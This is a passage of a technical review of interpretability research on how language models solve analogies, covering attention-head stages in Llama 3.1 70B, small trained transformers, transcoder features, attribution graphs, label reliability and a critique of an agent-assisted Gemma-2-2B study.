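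When the model answered wrongly, the correlation between the heads' outputs and the roles fell from 0.52 to 0.47 for symbol abstraction heads and from 0.63 to 0.49 for symbolic induction heads. The larger drop at the later step suggests that the model often marked the roles in the examples correctly but was less successful at carrying them over to the new line. Lee and colleagues inferred something similar from their repairs of entity analogies, where extracting the relation and applying it seemed to fail separately.

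To test whether the model needs these heads, the researchers ablated them in order of their scores, highest first. The probability of the right answer soon fell to zero for all three types. As controls, they ablated the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers instead, or heads chosen at random. In both cases they had to ablate almost all of the model's 5,120 heads to have the same effect.

The same-layer control rules out the possibility that any damage to those layers would have the same effect. But the ablation shows only that the model depends on the heads, not what they contribute. Testing for causal specificity, one of the four tests of a clean boundary, would require a second task, such as one where the prompt names the item to copy. Ablating the retrieval heads should impair performance on that task, but ablating the symbol abstraction heads should not. The patching contrasts offer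 partial evidence of specificity because they distinguish heads that carry roles from heads that carry tokens.

### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Ordinary induction heads continue repeated sequences. If "dax wug" appeared earlier and "dax" appears again, they raise the probability of "wug". Symbolic induction heads would similarly continue repeated sequences of roles, so Yang and colleagues checked whether the two types were the same heads. They also compared symbolic induction heads with the heads that produce function vectors.

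| Compared with the symbolic induction score | Correlation, first version | Correlation, extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary induction-head score | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Function-vector score (AIE) | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Symbolic induction heads therefore differ from ordinary induction heads but are largely the same as function-vector heads. This overlap is partly built into the method. The researchers calculated the function-vector scores on the same ABA and ABB rules, so both scores pick out heads that carry the rule to the final position. The overlap doesn't show that the same heads carry relations such as "antonym" or "capital of".

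When the researchers measured function-vector scores at the third items instead of the final position, the scores correlated with symbol abstraction (0.47) and hardly at all with symbolic induction (0.06). They conclude that symbol abstraction heads form a function vector for each example and that symbolic induction heads combine these vectors.

This comparison also helps to locate the intermediate layers. Yang and colleagues describe the layers as early, intermediate and later, and show them in heat maps without giving numerical ranges. Opiełka and colleagues found that head 18 in layer 31 was one of the most effective function-vector heads in the same model. If it is also a symbolic induction head, the intermediate layers include a relative depth of about 0.39, but this doesn't show where they begin or end. The study by Yang and colleagues provides strong evidence for the order of the three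 kinds of head, but it doesn't test how sharply their layers are separated.

### Other models and relations

The extended version covers 13 models from four families. Given ten examples, the nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families were almost perfect on identity rules. All nine, which have between 26 and 80 layers, had the three types of head in the same order.

The four GPT-2 models did poorly on the task. They had very few symbol abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB, which Yang and colleagues take as further evidence that the mechanism and the ability occur together. But the models also had heads that scored highly for symbolic induction. If such heads use roles supplied by symbol abstraction heads, it is unclear what input they used in GPT-2. A high score at the final position may therefore not show that all three steps are present.

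The researchers then tested Llama 3.1 70B on letter strings and verbal analogies. The letter-string task changed the last letter to its successor, as in "i j k" to "i j l", or the first letter to its predecessor. The verbal task used synonyms and antonyms. Its role contrast used pairs of problems with the same answer, such as "idle", which is a synonym of "lazy" and an antonym of "energetic".

The three types of head again appeared in early, intermediate and later layers, but they were not always the same heads. This table shows how well a head's score for one relation predicted its score for the other relation in the same task:

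| Head type | ABA and ABB | Successor and predecessor | Antonym and synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.54 | 0.57 | −0.63 |
| Retrieval | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.46 |

Yang and colleagues interpret the lower correlations as a sign that heads specialise in certain relations. The correlation of −0.63 may have another cause, since the two verbal problems differ in the query word as well as the relation. If a head carries only the meaning of the query word, copying its output from the "energetic" problem into the "lazy" problem would favour "active", which counts as a success. Copying in the other direction would favour "idle", which counts against the head. Many such heads would produce a negative correlation. The role contrast may therefore isolate the relation less well in verbal analogies than in identity rules, where the correlation is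 positive.

Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, traced the three steps in three model families while varying the number of examples. The heads were already active before accuracy was high, and the effect of individual heads grew up to eightfold between one example and ten. Patching in activations from prompts with a different number of examples raised accuracy on one-example prompts from 17% to 88%. A four-term analogy also has only one source pair, so the heads may likewise be active but too weak to produce the right answer.

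Wessel also added scaled function vectors to prompts with no examples, which raised accuracy to as much as 86%. The vectors could largely replace the symbolic induction step, but only if the retrieval step was intact. This is useful evidence that the two steps have different causal roles, even though both happen at the final position.

### Small models that apply the rule differently

If identity rules themselves require these three steps, any transformer that learns the rules should develop all three types of head. Li and Webb (2026) tested this in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* by training small transformers from scratch. Taylor Webb also co-wrote the 2025 study. The standard model had 12 layers with 12 heads each, the same dimensions as GPT-2 small. Each prompt had a single example and no separators, as in "dax wug dax mib zup".

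Li and Webb found that the model had developed three symbol abstraction heads in its first layer. These heads attended from the third item to the matching one and encoded the rule in much the same way for different tokens. Patching confirmed that they affected the answer.

The model copied both query tokens into the residual stream at the final position, in separate subspaces for A and B, instead of developing the other two types of head. Later layers rotated these subspaces if the rule was ABA and left them in place if it was ABB. This brought the right token into the part of the stream that determines the output.

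In a simplified picture, "mib" lies along a horizontal axis and "zup" along a vertical one, and the output depends only on the vertical axis. Without a rotation, the output is "zup". A quarter turn puts "mib" on the vertical axis, so the output becomes "mib".

The small model therefore gathers both tokens and then selects one, whereas Llama 3.1 70B appears to choose a role first and then fetch the token in that role.

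The rotation was gradual, but probe results could make it look sudden. Li and Webb trained probes on the final position under one rule to predict whether the first query token was the answer. They then tested the probes under the other rule, where a probe that had learned the token's role would make the wrong prediction.

| Layers (of 12) | Probe follows the role | Probe follows the answer |
|---|---|---|
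| 0–4 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 71% | 29% |
| 6 | 27% | 73% |
| 7–11 | 0% | 100% |

The two columns always add up to 100%, so they are a single measurement. A steady rotation could produce what seems to be a switch over only two layers, because a classifier that outputs only the stronger token can change its output suddenly. The top token in GPT-2 Medium likewise switched from "Poland" to "Warsaw" while the scores changed gradually.

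The evidence for the rotation is also weaker than that for the symbol abstraction heads. It comes from probes and plots of the activations, and Li and Webb did not intervene on the rotation itself.

### When does the model represent the rule?

Li and Webb also asked what kind of training data leads a model to represent roles independently of tokens. They averaged the activations at the third item over many ABA prompts to get a vector $\hat{e}_{A,\ell}$ for each layer $\ell$, and did the same with ABB prompts to get $\hat{e}_{B,\ell}$. In an ABA prompt, they then swapped the two in the residual stream $z_\ell$ at that position:

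$$z_\ell \leftarrow z_\ell - \hat{e}_{A,\ell} + \hat{e}_{B,\ell}$$

They did this in every layer at once. The flip rate is the share of prompts where the model then gives the answer that the opposite rule requires. They measured it when the model first reached 95% accuracy.

| Vocabulary size | Number of rules | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0% |
| 100 | 2 | 5% |
| 500 or more | 2 | Close to 100% |
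| 100 | 10 | 95% |

A model trained on a small vocabulary could learn the task without a role code that transfers between prompts. Li and Webb suggest that it relied on simple token statistics. With much longer training, the flip rate eventually rose in these models too. The effect of the number of rules is harder to interpret. The ten rules had five items each and the two rules had three, so longer examples might have contributed to the increase.

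Depth was not essential either. With a vocabulary of 50, a model with two layers and two heads per layer had a flip rate of 96% when it first learned the task, compared with 0% for the 12-layer model. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) also reports that a two-layer model can learn and complete an abstract template.

Li and Webb then trained an MLP-only network with four hidden layers and no attention. It received all the tokens at once, and its flip rate was 100% in all five runs. When certain tokens always had the same role in training, its flip rate fell in a similar way to the transformers'. They conclude that varied training data matters more than the transformer architecture for developing symbolic mechanisms.

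A network without attention has no attention heads, so the flip rate must measure something more general. It shows that the network represents the rule in a consistent direction that affects the answer. It doesn't show how or in which layer the network computes the rule, especially since the researchers changed every layer at once. Li and Webb say they don't yet know how the MLP network does the task.

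These results show that completing identity rules doesn't require three stages. The three stages in Llama 3.1 70B may still be real, because the small models had an easier problem, with one fixed format and usually only two rules. Li and Webb suggest that a model may need more varied rules, and more uncertainty about which one applies, before it develops symbolic induction and retrieval heads. If so, the stages reflect the range of tasks a model learned in training, and two models could divide the same analogy into different stages.

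### From identity rules to "Paris is to France"

Unlike an identity rule, an entity analogy requires the model to use stored facts. The model can recognise that "dax" matches "dax" by comparing the two tokens, but the spelling of "Paris" and "France" doesn't show that one is the capital of the other. Inferring that relation probably takes more MLP computation before any head can mark a role.

Applying the relation also differs, because retrieval heads can copy "mib" from the prompt, but "Germany" doesn't appear in the Paris analogy. In the letter-string tasks, most of the MLPs' causal effect in Llama 3.1 70B came after the retrieval heads. Yang and colleagues infer that the model first retrieves a letter from the query and then uses MLPs to change it into the next or previous letter, much as an MLP in GPT-2 Medium turned "Poland" into "Warsaw". For the Paris analogy, retrieval heads might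 similarly fetch "Berlin" and later MLPs might turn it into "Germany". That would add a fourth step to the scheme, although the relational information that Lee and colleagues found at the third item suggests that some of the work happens before retrieval.

The verbal analogies are the closest test of whether the scheme extends to stored knowledge, and they support it only partly. The three kinds of head came in broadly the same order as for identity rules, but head scores in the two tasks correlated at only 0.08 for symbol abstraction, 0.36 for symbolic induction and −0.10 for retrieval. Knowing which heads complete ABA patterns would help little in finding the heads that complete antonym analogies. This is also a reason for caution in using the three-part scheme to interpret features in Gemma models.

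Testing capitals this way would be difficult. The role contrast requires two relations that give the same answer for different query words, and each query must also have a valid answer under the other relation. Synonyms and antonyms meet both conditions, but "capital of" and "currency of" fail the first because no word is both a capital and a currency.

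## Dividing layers by feature labels and activation strength

The three-step account of identity rules concerns attention heads, but completing the Paris example also requires recalling stored facts, and much of that recall happens in MLPs. Researchers can break an MLP's activity into thousands of features and give each a short label. To divide a model into bands, they can then collect the features that are active during an analogy, sort them by layer, and draw a boundary wherever the kind of label changes.

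Alagbe, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Analogical Reasoning in Gemma-2-2B*, divided a 26-layer model this way, using five prompts, including the Paris example. They report that layers 0 to 4 parse the template "X is to Y as Z is to", layers 5 to 9 recognise an analogy, and layers 10 to 13 integrate the relation with knowledge of the subject. The study is self-published, and a coding agent, Claude Code, did much of the work. According to the supplement, the agent's first instruction was to find "the analogical circuit", test its most important features and write a research paper about it.

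### Replacing MLPs with readable features

The hidden units of an MLP are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. A transcoder is a second network that learns to imitate the MLP with units that are easier to read. It takes the MLP's input $x$ and computes an approximation $\hat{y}$ of the MLP's output:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

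The entries of $f(x)$ are the feature activations, most of which $\sigma$ sets to zero. Each feature has a row in $W_{\text{enc}}$, which determines which inputs activate it, and a column in $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is the vector it adds to the output when active. A sparse autoencoder has the same form but reconstructs its own input, so it describes what a set of activations contains, whereas a transcoder describes how an MLP transforms them.

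Alagbe and colleagues used transcoders from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a collection released for Google's Gemma 2 models. The transcoders have 16,384 features for each of the 26 layers, or 425,984 in total. They imitate the model's MLPs imperfectly. Lieberum and colleagues found that replacing Gemma's MLPs with transcoders worsened the model's predictions more than using sparse autoencoders trained on the MLPs' outputs, at the same number of active features. Earlier researchers had found the opposite in GPT-2 small. Possible reasons for the discrepancy include Gemma's different type of MLP and mistakes in either team's code.

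Alagbe and colleagues describe their transcoders as cross-layer, but this appears to be an error. Lieberum and colleagues trained each transcoder to map an MLP's input to that MLP's output, and Neuronpedia, the public website the agent used to analyse the model, lists the set as "Per Layer Transcoders". The features of a cross-layer transcoder instead read the residual stream at one layer and help to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

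The distinction affects how many layers a band appears to span. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that when a feature persists through several layers, each layer's dictionary may learn it again. Alagbe and colleagues found features labelled "analogies" in layer 5, "analogies or comparisons" in layer 8 and "comparison between two things" in layer 9. These could be three successive steps or three copies of the same information. If they are copies, a cross-layer transcoder might represent them with a single feature in layer 5, and the band would shrink to one layer. A cross-layer transcoder is publicly available for this model, and repeating the analysis with it would help distinguish the two cases.

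### From features to an attribution graph

A list of active features doesn't show which ones affect the answer. To find those, Alagbe and colleagues used attribution graphs. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. They replaced the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder of 30 million features. For each prompt, they kept the attention patterns from the original run fixed and added "error nodes" to make up for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.

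With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for the edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation. The weight $w_{s \to t}$ combines the vector the source writes, the fixed path through the layers in between, and the direction the target reads. If the activation is 8 and the weight is 0.25, the source adds 2 to the target's input. The researchers then remove nodes and edges that contribute little to the model's answer.

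In their introductory example, Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph contained features for Dallas, for Texas and for saying "Austin". The researchers grouped related features by hand and fixed the labels and groups before testing them. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, the model answered "Sacramento". They treat a graph as a source of hypotheses because it describes the replacement model, not the original. They report satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

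Fixing the attention patterns leaves out a large part of what an analogy requires. A graph can trace the information that passes through a head, but it can't show why the head attended to a particular position. The symbol abstraction heads in Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, work largely by finding the earlier token that matches. Alagbe and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't capture the contributions of attention heads.

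Their agent requested one graph per prompt from Neuronpedia:

| Prompt | Answer | Probability | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is to France as Berlin is to | Germany | 97.3% | 930 | 25,915 |
| Paris is to France as Rome is to | Italy | 97.4% | 963 | 27,608 |
| Paris is to France as Tokyo is to | Japan | 99.0% | 905 | 22,414 |
| Doctor is to hospital as teacher is to | school | 48.6% | 1,040 | 35,481 |
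| Fish is to water as bird is to | air | 11.7% | 1,071 | 38,741 |

A node is usually one feature at one token position, so a feature can appear several times in a graph. The model gave "air" a low probability, so one of the five graphs describes an analogy the model barely completed. Alagbe and colleagues also didn't check whether the model needed the source pair.

Each node has an "influence" score, and a lower score probably means a more important node. The highest score in every graph is 0.80, the same as the cut-off the agent set for keeping nodes. Such cut-offs are usually cumulative. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), for example, keeps the strongest features until together they account for 80% of the effect on the output. The influence score is therefore probably a running total over nodes ranked from strongest to weakest. Alagbe and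 colleagues instead treat a higher score as more important. They describe the layer 8 feature "analogies or comparisons", with an average score of 0.533, as one of the most influential. It may well be, because that is the lowest score they list for a recurring feature.

### What the five graphs share

To find features that the analogies have in common, Alagbe and colleagues compared the graphs. If $G_i$ is the set of features in graph $i$, the features present in at least $k$ of the five graphs are

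$$\mathcal{C}_k = \Big\{ f : \sum_{i=1}^{5} \mathbf{1}[f \in G_i] \ge k \Big\}$$

They found 510 features in at least three graphs, 277 in at least four and 180 in all five. Chance doesn't explain this overlap, since five random sets of 1,000 features, drawn from more than 400,000, would have almost no features in common. But the overlap may not all come from analogy, because the prompts have much else in common.

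All five prompts use the same template, so five of their eight words are identical ("is", "to", "as", "is" and "to"). Any feature that responds to these words can enter the shared set, even if it is unrelated to analogies. The three prompts about capitals are also identical up to "as". Because a transformer's activations at each position depend only on that position and earlier ones, the activations at the first five positions are the same in all three. A feature can therefore count as present in three graphs because of the same opening text. The 510 features are weak evidence of a mechanism that works across subjects, while the 180 are better evidence because they also appear in the prompts about a teacher and a bird.

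The counts in the study fit this explanation. The features for "the word 'to'" in layer 0 and "'to' followed by a verb" in layer 1 each appear 10 times, or twice per graph on average, as they would if they responded to both occurrences of "to". The layer 5 "analogies" feature appears 11 times. A feature labelled "code snippets and license agreements" appears 22 times, more than any feature with a label about analogies. Alagbe and colleagues suggest that the rigid template resembles legal definitions and code comments. They do not count such features as part of the analogy mechanism.

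Counts above five also raise a doubt about the total of 180, because the published tables count nodes, while the formula counts graphs. If the software applied the threshold of five to nodes, a feature at three positions in one graph and two in another would count as shared by all five graphs. Alagbe and colleagues don't give the token positions of the shared features. Those positions would have made this easy to check, and would also have shown whether the "analogies" feature is active at "France", where the relation first becomes available, or only at the final "to".

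A more basic limitation is that the first three prompts depend on "capital of", while the fourth depends on a place of work and the fifth on a habitat. A feature that represented only "capital of" should be absent from the last two graphs, so the intersection would remove it. By design, the 180 shared features can represent the form of an analogy or the general idea of one, but not the specific relation between Berlin and Germany.

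Two controls would help separate the effect of the template from that of the analogy. The first would keep the analogy but change the wording, as in "Paris : France :: Berlin :". The second would keep the template but remove the relation, as in "Spoon is to Tuesday as Berlin is to". A feature for analogies should still activate with the first control, and activate less or not at all with the second. Alagbe and colleagues compared their results with prompts of the form "The capital of X is", where the "analogies" features were not among the most common. But these prompts lack both the analogy and the template, so the comparison can't show which one the features respond to.

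### How far automatic labels can be trusted

The labels come from Neuronpedia, which uses a language model to write a short description of each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly. There are hundreds of thousands of features, too many for a person to inspect, so some automation is necessary. A description may be wrong, or it may fit the strongest examples but miss what the feature does in a particular prompt.

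Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, found such errors in Gemma-2-2B itself, although they used sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders. They call Neuronpedia's descriptions "often unreliable". For prompts about Spain, none of the feature groups they extracted had a description mentioning Spain. Some groups for the word "beautiful" included features described as being about Scotland, and some groups for translation languages had descriptions about programming.

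A label can also describe a typical cue for a concept instead of the concept itself. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that respond much more strongly to written reasoning than to other text. Inserting a few words associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning activated between 45% and 90% of the features across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They tested the rest with counterexamples that a language model helped to write, including paraphrased reasoning that no longer activated the feature, and no feature passed all the tests.

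Their explanation is that sparse methods favour simple cues because training penalises a dictionary for every feature it uses. A recurring word such as "wait" needs only one feature, while the many forms that reasoning can take would need many. The same could easily happen with analogies, where "is to" is a frequent and stable cue. One could test the layer 5 "analogies" feature with a sentence that uses "is to" without drawing an analogy, such as "The bridge is to close, as the tunnel is to reopen". If the feature responds strongly, "phrases with 'is to'" may be a more accurate label, and the feature would belong in the template band.

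The reliability of labels may also vary with depth, which matters when labels define the bands. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) examined Neuronpedia labels for Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers. Karne selected features whose labels described a meaning and which were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. These features were up to four times as likely to fail to activate on the same meaning in Serbian as in a reworded English sentence, and the gap grew with depth. This is an upper bound, because Karne chose features that responded to English and Russian. The study used another model and provides little direct evidence about English analogies, but it is a reason not to assume that a label from layer 13 is as complete as one from layer 0.

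Asking a language model to check the labels doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), a language model and three psychologists judged the same 723 candidate features. The model accepted 286, the psychologists accepted 138, and both accepted 103. The model found about three-quarters of the features that the psychologists accepted, but the psychologists rejected nearly two-thirds of the model's choices.

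### What random models show about the labels

Researchers can also check these methods by applying them to an untrained model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They had a language model label a sample of features, then measured how well the labels predicted which tokens would activate each feature. In many settings, the scores for trained and random models were similar. A good label can therefore describe a pattern already present in the text, such as a particular word, rather than something the model learned.

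Trained and random models did differ in how many different tokens their later-layer features responded to. In trained models these features responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few. The change in Gemma's labels from "the word 'to'" to "analogies" is therefore probably a result of training. But Heap and colleagues found their trend with ordinary text, not analogies. One would expect a shift from words to concepts in almost any prompt, so the shift doesn't by itself show that the model solves an analogy in stages.

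*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies a similar test to sparse dictionaries, comparing fully trained autoencoders with versions in which part of the network stays at its random starting values. The partly random versions did only modestly worse on several standard measures. The gap was 3% to 8% for detecting a concept with the five best features together. Good scores on such measures are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the units a model computes with.

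Testing a feature on varied prompts can make its label more trustworthy. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, worked with Gemma-2-2B and a cross-layer transcoder. In the Dallas prompt, one feature was active only on "is", so it looked like a detector for that word. In other prompts it responded to "is", "the" and "as", and in each case "capital" came next. They therefore labelled it as a feature that promotes the word "capital".

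Birardi and Paulo then tested whether features grouped in this way controlled the answer. They suppressed the features their method had grouped for one of 49 other US states and activated the groups for Dallas, Texas and Austin. The model switched to "Austin" in 40 cases when the activated groups also came from their method, in 38 when people had made those groups by hand, and in none when the activated features were random. Labels can evidently be good enough to predict an intervention's effect, but Birardi and Paulo chose theirs by comparing prompts. Alagbe and colleagues retrieved existing labels and made no such comparison for the analogy features.

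### Three bands from eleven labels

Of the 180 shared features, Alagbe and colleagues list only a few with labels. Eleven of them make up the three bands:

| Band | Layers (of 26) | Relative depth | Features and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 0–4 | 0–0.15 | Layer 0 #11651, "the word 'to'"; layer 1 #11356, "the word 'to' followed by a verb"; layer 2 #11475, "the word 'refers' and related words"; layer 4 #10752, "uses of the verb 'to be' preceded by 'to'"; layer 5 #9672, "the phrase 'it is to'" |
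| Analogy recognition | 5–9 | 0.19–0.35 | Layer 5 #5793, "analogies"; layer 5 #2141, comparisons with public figures; layer 8 #13766, "analogies or comparisons"; layer 9 #13344, "phrases suggesting uncertainty or comparison between two things" |
| Integration | 10–13 | 0.38–0.50 | Layer 11 #15947, "references to historical or social change"; layer 13 #10969, "comparisons between disciplines and relationships between concepts" |

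One of the template band's five features is in layer 5, the same layer as "analogies", although the band is supposed to end at layer 4. The labels therefore show that the two functions overlap in layer 5, rather than one replacing the other between layers 4 and 5.

Alagbe and colleagues define the second band as the features in layers 5 to 9 whose labels mention analogies, comparisons or relational structure. This definition leaves out any exceptions, so no feature could count as evidence against the boundary. It excludes "The phrase 'it is to'" and a layer 6 feature about code and legal language because of their labels, even though both lie in the right layers. It also excludes "Comparisons between disciplines and relationships between concepts", which has a suitable label, because of its layer.

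The third band has the least support. Its layer 11 label has no obvious connection to analogies, so the only evidence for a separate function is one feature in layer 13. That feature's label is about comparisons, like those in layers 8 and 9, and does not indicate that the model is combining a relation with knowledge about Berlin. The boundary between layers 9 and 10 could equally well be at layer 12, or not exist.

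The published counts by layer don't resolve this:

| Layers | Shared features listed | Average per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 1–4 | 19 | 4.8 |
| 5–6 | 12 | 6 |
| 8–13 | 7 | 1.2 |
| Total | 50 | |

Alagbe and colleagues describe layers 5 and 6 as a hub because they have more shared features than neighbouring layers, but they have little more than one extra feature per layer compared with layers 1 to 4. The table accounts for only 50 of the 180 shared features. If its rows are complete, the other 130 must be in layer 7 and layers 14 to 25, so most of the shared features would be outside the three bands. The round total makes it more likely that the table covers only a selection, such as the 50 most frequent features, in which case it can't show how the full set is distributed.

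Layers 14 to 25 have no band. Alagbe and colleagues say that these layers retrieve knowledge and prepare the output, but they don't divide them or support this claim with labels as they do for the other layers. The scheme therefore leaves out almost half of the model, including the part that probably applies the relation. It also leaves out layer 21, where Minegishi and colleagues found corresponding entities clearly aligned in the same model.

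### Why stronger activation doesn't mark a boundary

Alagbe and colleagues also support their bands with the strength of the shared features:

| Layers | Role in the study | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Template | 1.5–6.4 |
| 5 | Analogy recognition | 7.4–11.1 |
| 8–9 | Comparison | About 13.4 |
| 10–13 | Integration | 9.1–16.3 |

They describe this as a monotonic increase, one that never reverses, but the ranges don't show that. The lowest value for layers 10 to 13 is 9.1, below the figure for layers 8 and 9 and inside the range for layer 5. The averages might still rise at every step, but the table doesn't give them.

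Even a steady increase in activation would not locate a boundary. If activation grew by the same amount in every layer, measuring it at layers 0, 5, 8–9 and 10–13 would still give four distinct levels. The first boundary is placed between layers 4 and 5, but there are no values for layers 1 to 4. Locating it would require a value for every layer and a clearly steeper change from layer 4 to layer 5 than elsewhere.

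Depth also affects the scale of feature activations. Lieberum and colleagues gave every feature's output vector a length of one, so a feature with an activation of 10 adds a vector of length 10 to the MLP's output. The transcoder's input has the same length in every layer because Gemma normalises it first, but the output it must reproduce varies in length. Lieberum and colleagues note that raw activations can differ by orders of magnitude between layers and between parts of a layer. Features will tend to have higher activations where the MLP writes larger vectors, and later layers may write larger vectors simply because the residual stream they add to has grown.

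On the study's Rome prompt, a feature in layer 25 reaches an activation of 265.2, about 16 times the highest value in the integration band. If activation strength measured the model's progress on the analogy, nearly all of that progress would come after the last band. Dividing each activation by the typical activation of other features in the same layer would give a fairer comparison. A rise would be worth explaining if it remained after this correction and did not occur in prompts without an analogy.

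### Whether the boundaries came from the data

Alagbe and colleagues write that they did not have to impose the boundaries in advance, but the coding agent's prompt in their supplement makes this harder to assess. In it, they ask the agent whether the labels fall into recognisable groups, and suggest structural features in early layers, domain knowledge in middle layers and answer selection in late layers as examples. They also tell the agent to use a function that sorts the nodes of each graph into early, middle and late bands before describing them.

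However, this prompt comes from a later session. The instruction that started the project doesn't mention bands, and the supplement describes its output as the raw results that the team later refined into the paper. The suggested groups also differ from the published ones, which place analogy recognition in layers 5 to 9 and end halfway through the model. So there is no proof that the prompt produced the bands, but Alagbe and colleagues don't show when the boundaries first appeared or who chose them.

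The published paper also cites the three types of attention head in Llama 3.1 70B as a parallel. An agent that knows of a three-stage account could easily arrange a list of labels to match it. The reference list credits the 2025 paper on concept vectors by Opiełka and colleagues to other researchers, which suggests that the text was not checked thoroughly.

A simple test would be to shuffle the labels among the layers and give the agent the same instructions. If it also found three plausible bands in the shuffled list, the original bands would mean little. Another test would be to have several people mark the boundaries independently, without knowing which results to expect, and compare their answers.

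The main causal evidence for the bands comes from steering experiments, in which the agent suppressed selected features and recorded how the answers changed. These experiments can show whether the chosen features affect the answers, but they can't correct flaws in how the labels were selected or provide data for the missing layers.

### Relation features in the second half of the same model

Deng and colleagues also grouped features in Gemma-2-2B, but found the relations in much later layers. They used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream and began with three sets of prompts: facts about ten countries (capital, currency and language), translations of English words, and changes to verbs such as the past tense. The prompts gave worked examples, such as "The capital city of Peru is Lima", and ended with an unfinished sentence about another country.

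For each prompt, Deng and colleagues took the five strongest features at every token position and layer. They connected two features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the tokens had a correlation above 0.9. They then removed any feature that is active on more than 1% of tokens in ordinary text, because such features are usually too general to interpret. The features that remained connected formed separate groups, which they call components.

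They identified what a component did by removing it. When asked for China's capital, the model normally gives "Beijing" a probability of 97%. Without the component for China, its top answers were the capitals of other countries, led by Madrid at 39%. Removing the component for capitals instead lowered "Beijing" to about 6%, and no clear answer replaced it. They then suppressed one component and strengthened another, for example to make the model answer a question about China as if it were about Nigeria.

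| Task | Changed the item | Changed the relation | Changed both | Where the relation components lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% | Mostly the last quarter to half of the layers |
| Translation | 75% | 98% | 64% | Mostly the last quarter to half of the layers |
| Verb changes | 48% | 23% | 19% | Spread more widely, but denser in later layers |

The percentages measure how often the model gave the intended new answer. For country facts, they are strong evidence that the components affect the item and the relation separately. The last half of a 26-layer model begins at layer 13, where the last band of Alagbe and colleagues ends. By contrast, eight of the ten country components began in the first layer.

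The late position may depend partly on the method. The prompts name the relation, so the model doesn't have to infer it from a pair of words. Deng and colleagues also selected components for their effect on the output, which would favour features that promote a type of answer, such as the name of a capital, over features in earlier layers that detect a relation. The result may also depend on the dictionary, since their method succeeded only about 27% of the time with transcoders on the translation task.

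Their components don't divide neatly by layer either. Some of the country components, including the one for China, extend through nearly all the layers, so items and relations share the later layers. A border at layer 13 would put most of the relation features in the later group, but it would split the features for China between the two groups.

The two studies report different layers, but their findings could both hold because they looked for different kinds of features. Alagbe and colleagues kept only features that were present regardless of the relation, while Deng and colleagues looked for features specific to one relation. Gemma-2-2B may well represent the form of an analogy in its early layers and "capital of" mainly in the second half of its layers. Testing this would require applying the coactivation method to prompts such as the Paris example, where the model has to infer the relation,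 and comparing analogies about capitals with analogies about currencies.

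## Testing a band by suppressing its features

Feature steering can test whether the model needs a feature to answer "Germany", which a label such as "analogies" can't show. The experimenter strengthens or weakens the feature while the model runs and checks whether the answer changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Analogical Reasoning in Gemma-2-2B* reports 159 such tests. The paper's three bands are template (layers 0–4 of 26), analogy recognition (5–9) and integration (10–13).

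### What steering does

In its usual form, steering adds a multiple of a feature's output vector $d_f$ to the residual stream at the feature's layer $\ell$:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha\, d_f$$

The strength $\alpha$ is positive when boosting a feature and negative when suppressing it. If a feature has an activation of 10, a strength of −10 cancels it exactly. A strength of −20 leaves $-10\,d_f$ in the stream, as if the feature had a negative activation, which never happens in a normal run.

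Alagbe and colleagues suppressed features at a strength of −20 with a "strength multiplier" of 4. The recognition band's features have activations of about 7 to 13, so −20 alone would more than cancel them. If the multiplier turns −20 into −80, as its name suggests, the suppression was about six to eleven times each feature's normal activation.

Suppressing a set of features tests whether the set is necessary for an answer. Boosting it on a prompt that would otherwise lead to a different answer tests whether it is sufficient. The effect is specific only if suppressing the set leaves unrelated abilities intact and suppressing other features just as strongly does less harm. Otherwise the result may only show that the model is sensitive to large disturbances.

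### One feature at a time

Alagbe and colleagues first suppressed nine of the labelled features separately. The table gives the first token of the new answer:

| Suppressed feature | Berlin, Rome, Tokyo | Teacher | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Germany, Italy, Japan | school | air |
| Layer 0, "the word 'to'" | Berlin, Rome, Tokyo | school | water |
| Layer 1, "'to' followed by a verb" | no change | no change | no change |
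| Layer 4, "'to be' preceded by 'to'" | no change | classroom | sky |
| Layer 5, "the phrase 'it is to'" | no change | no change | sky |
| Layer 5, "analogies" | no change | no change | no change |
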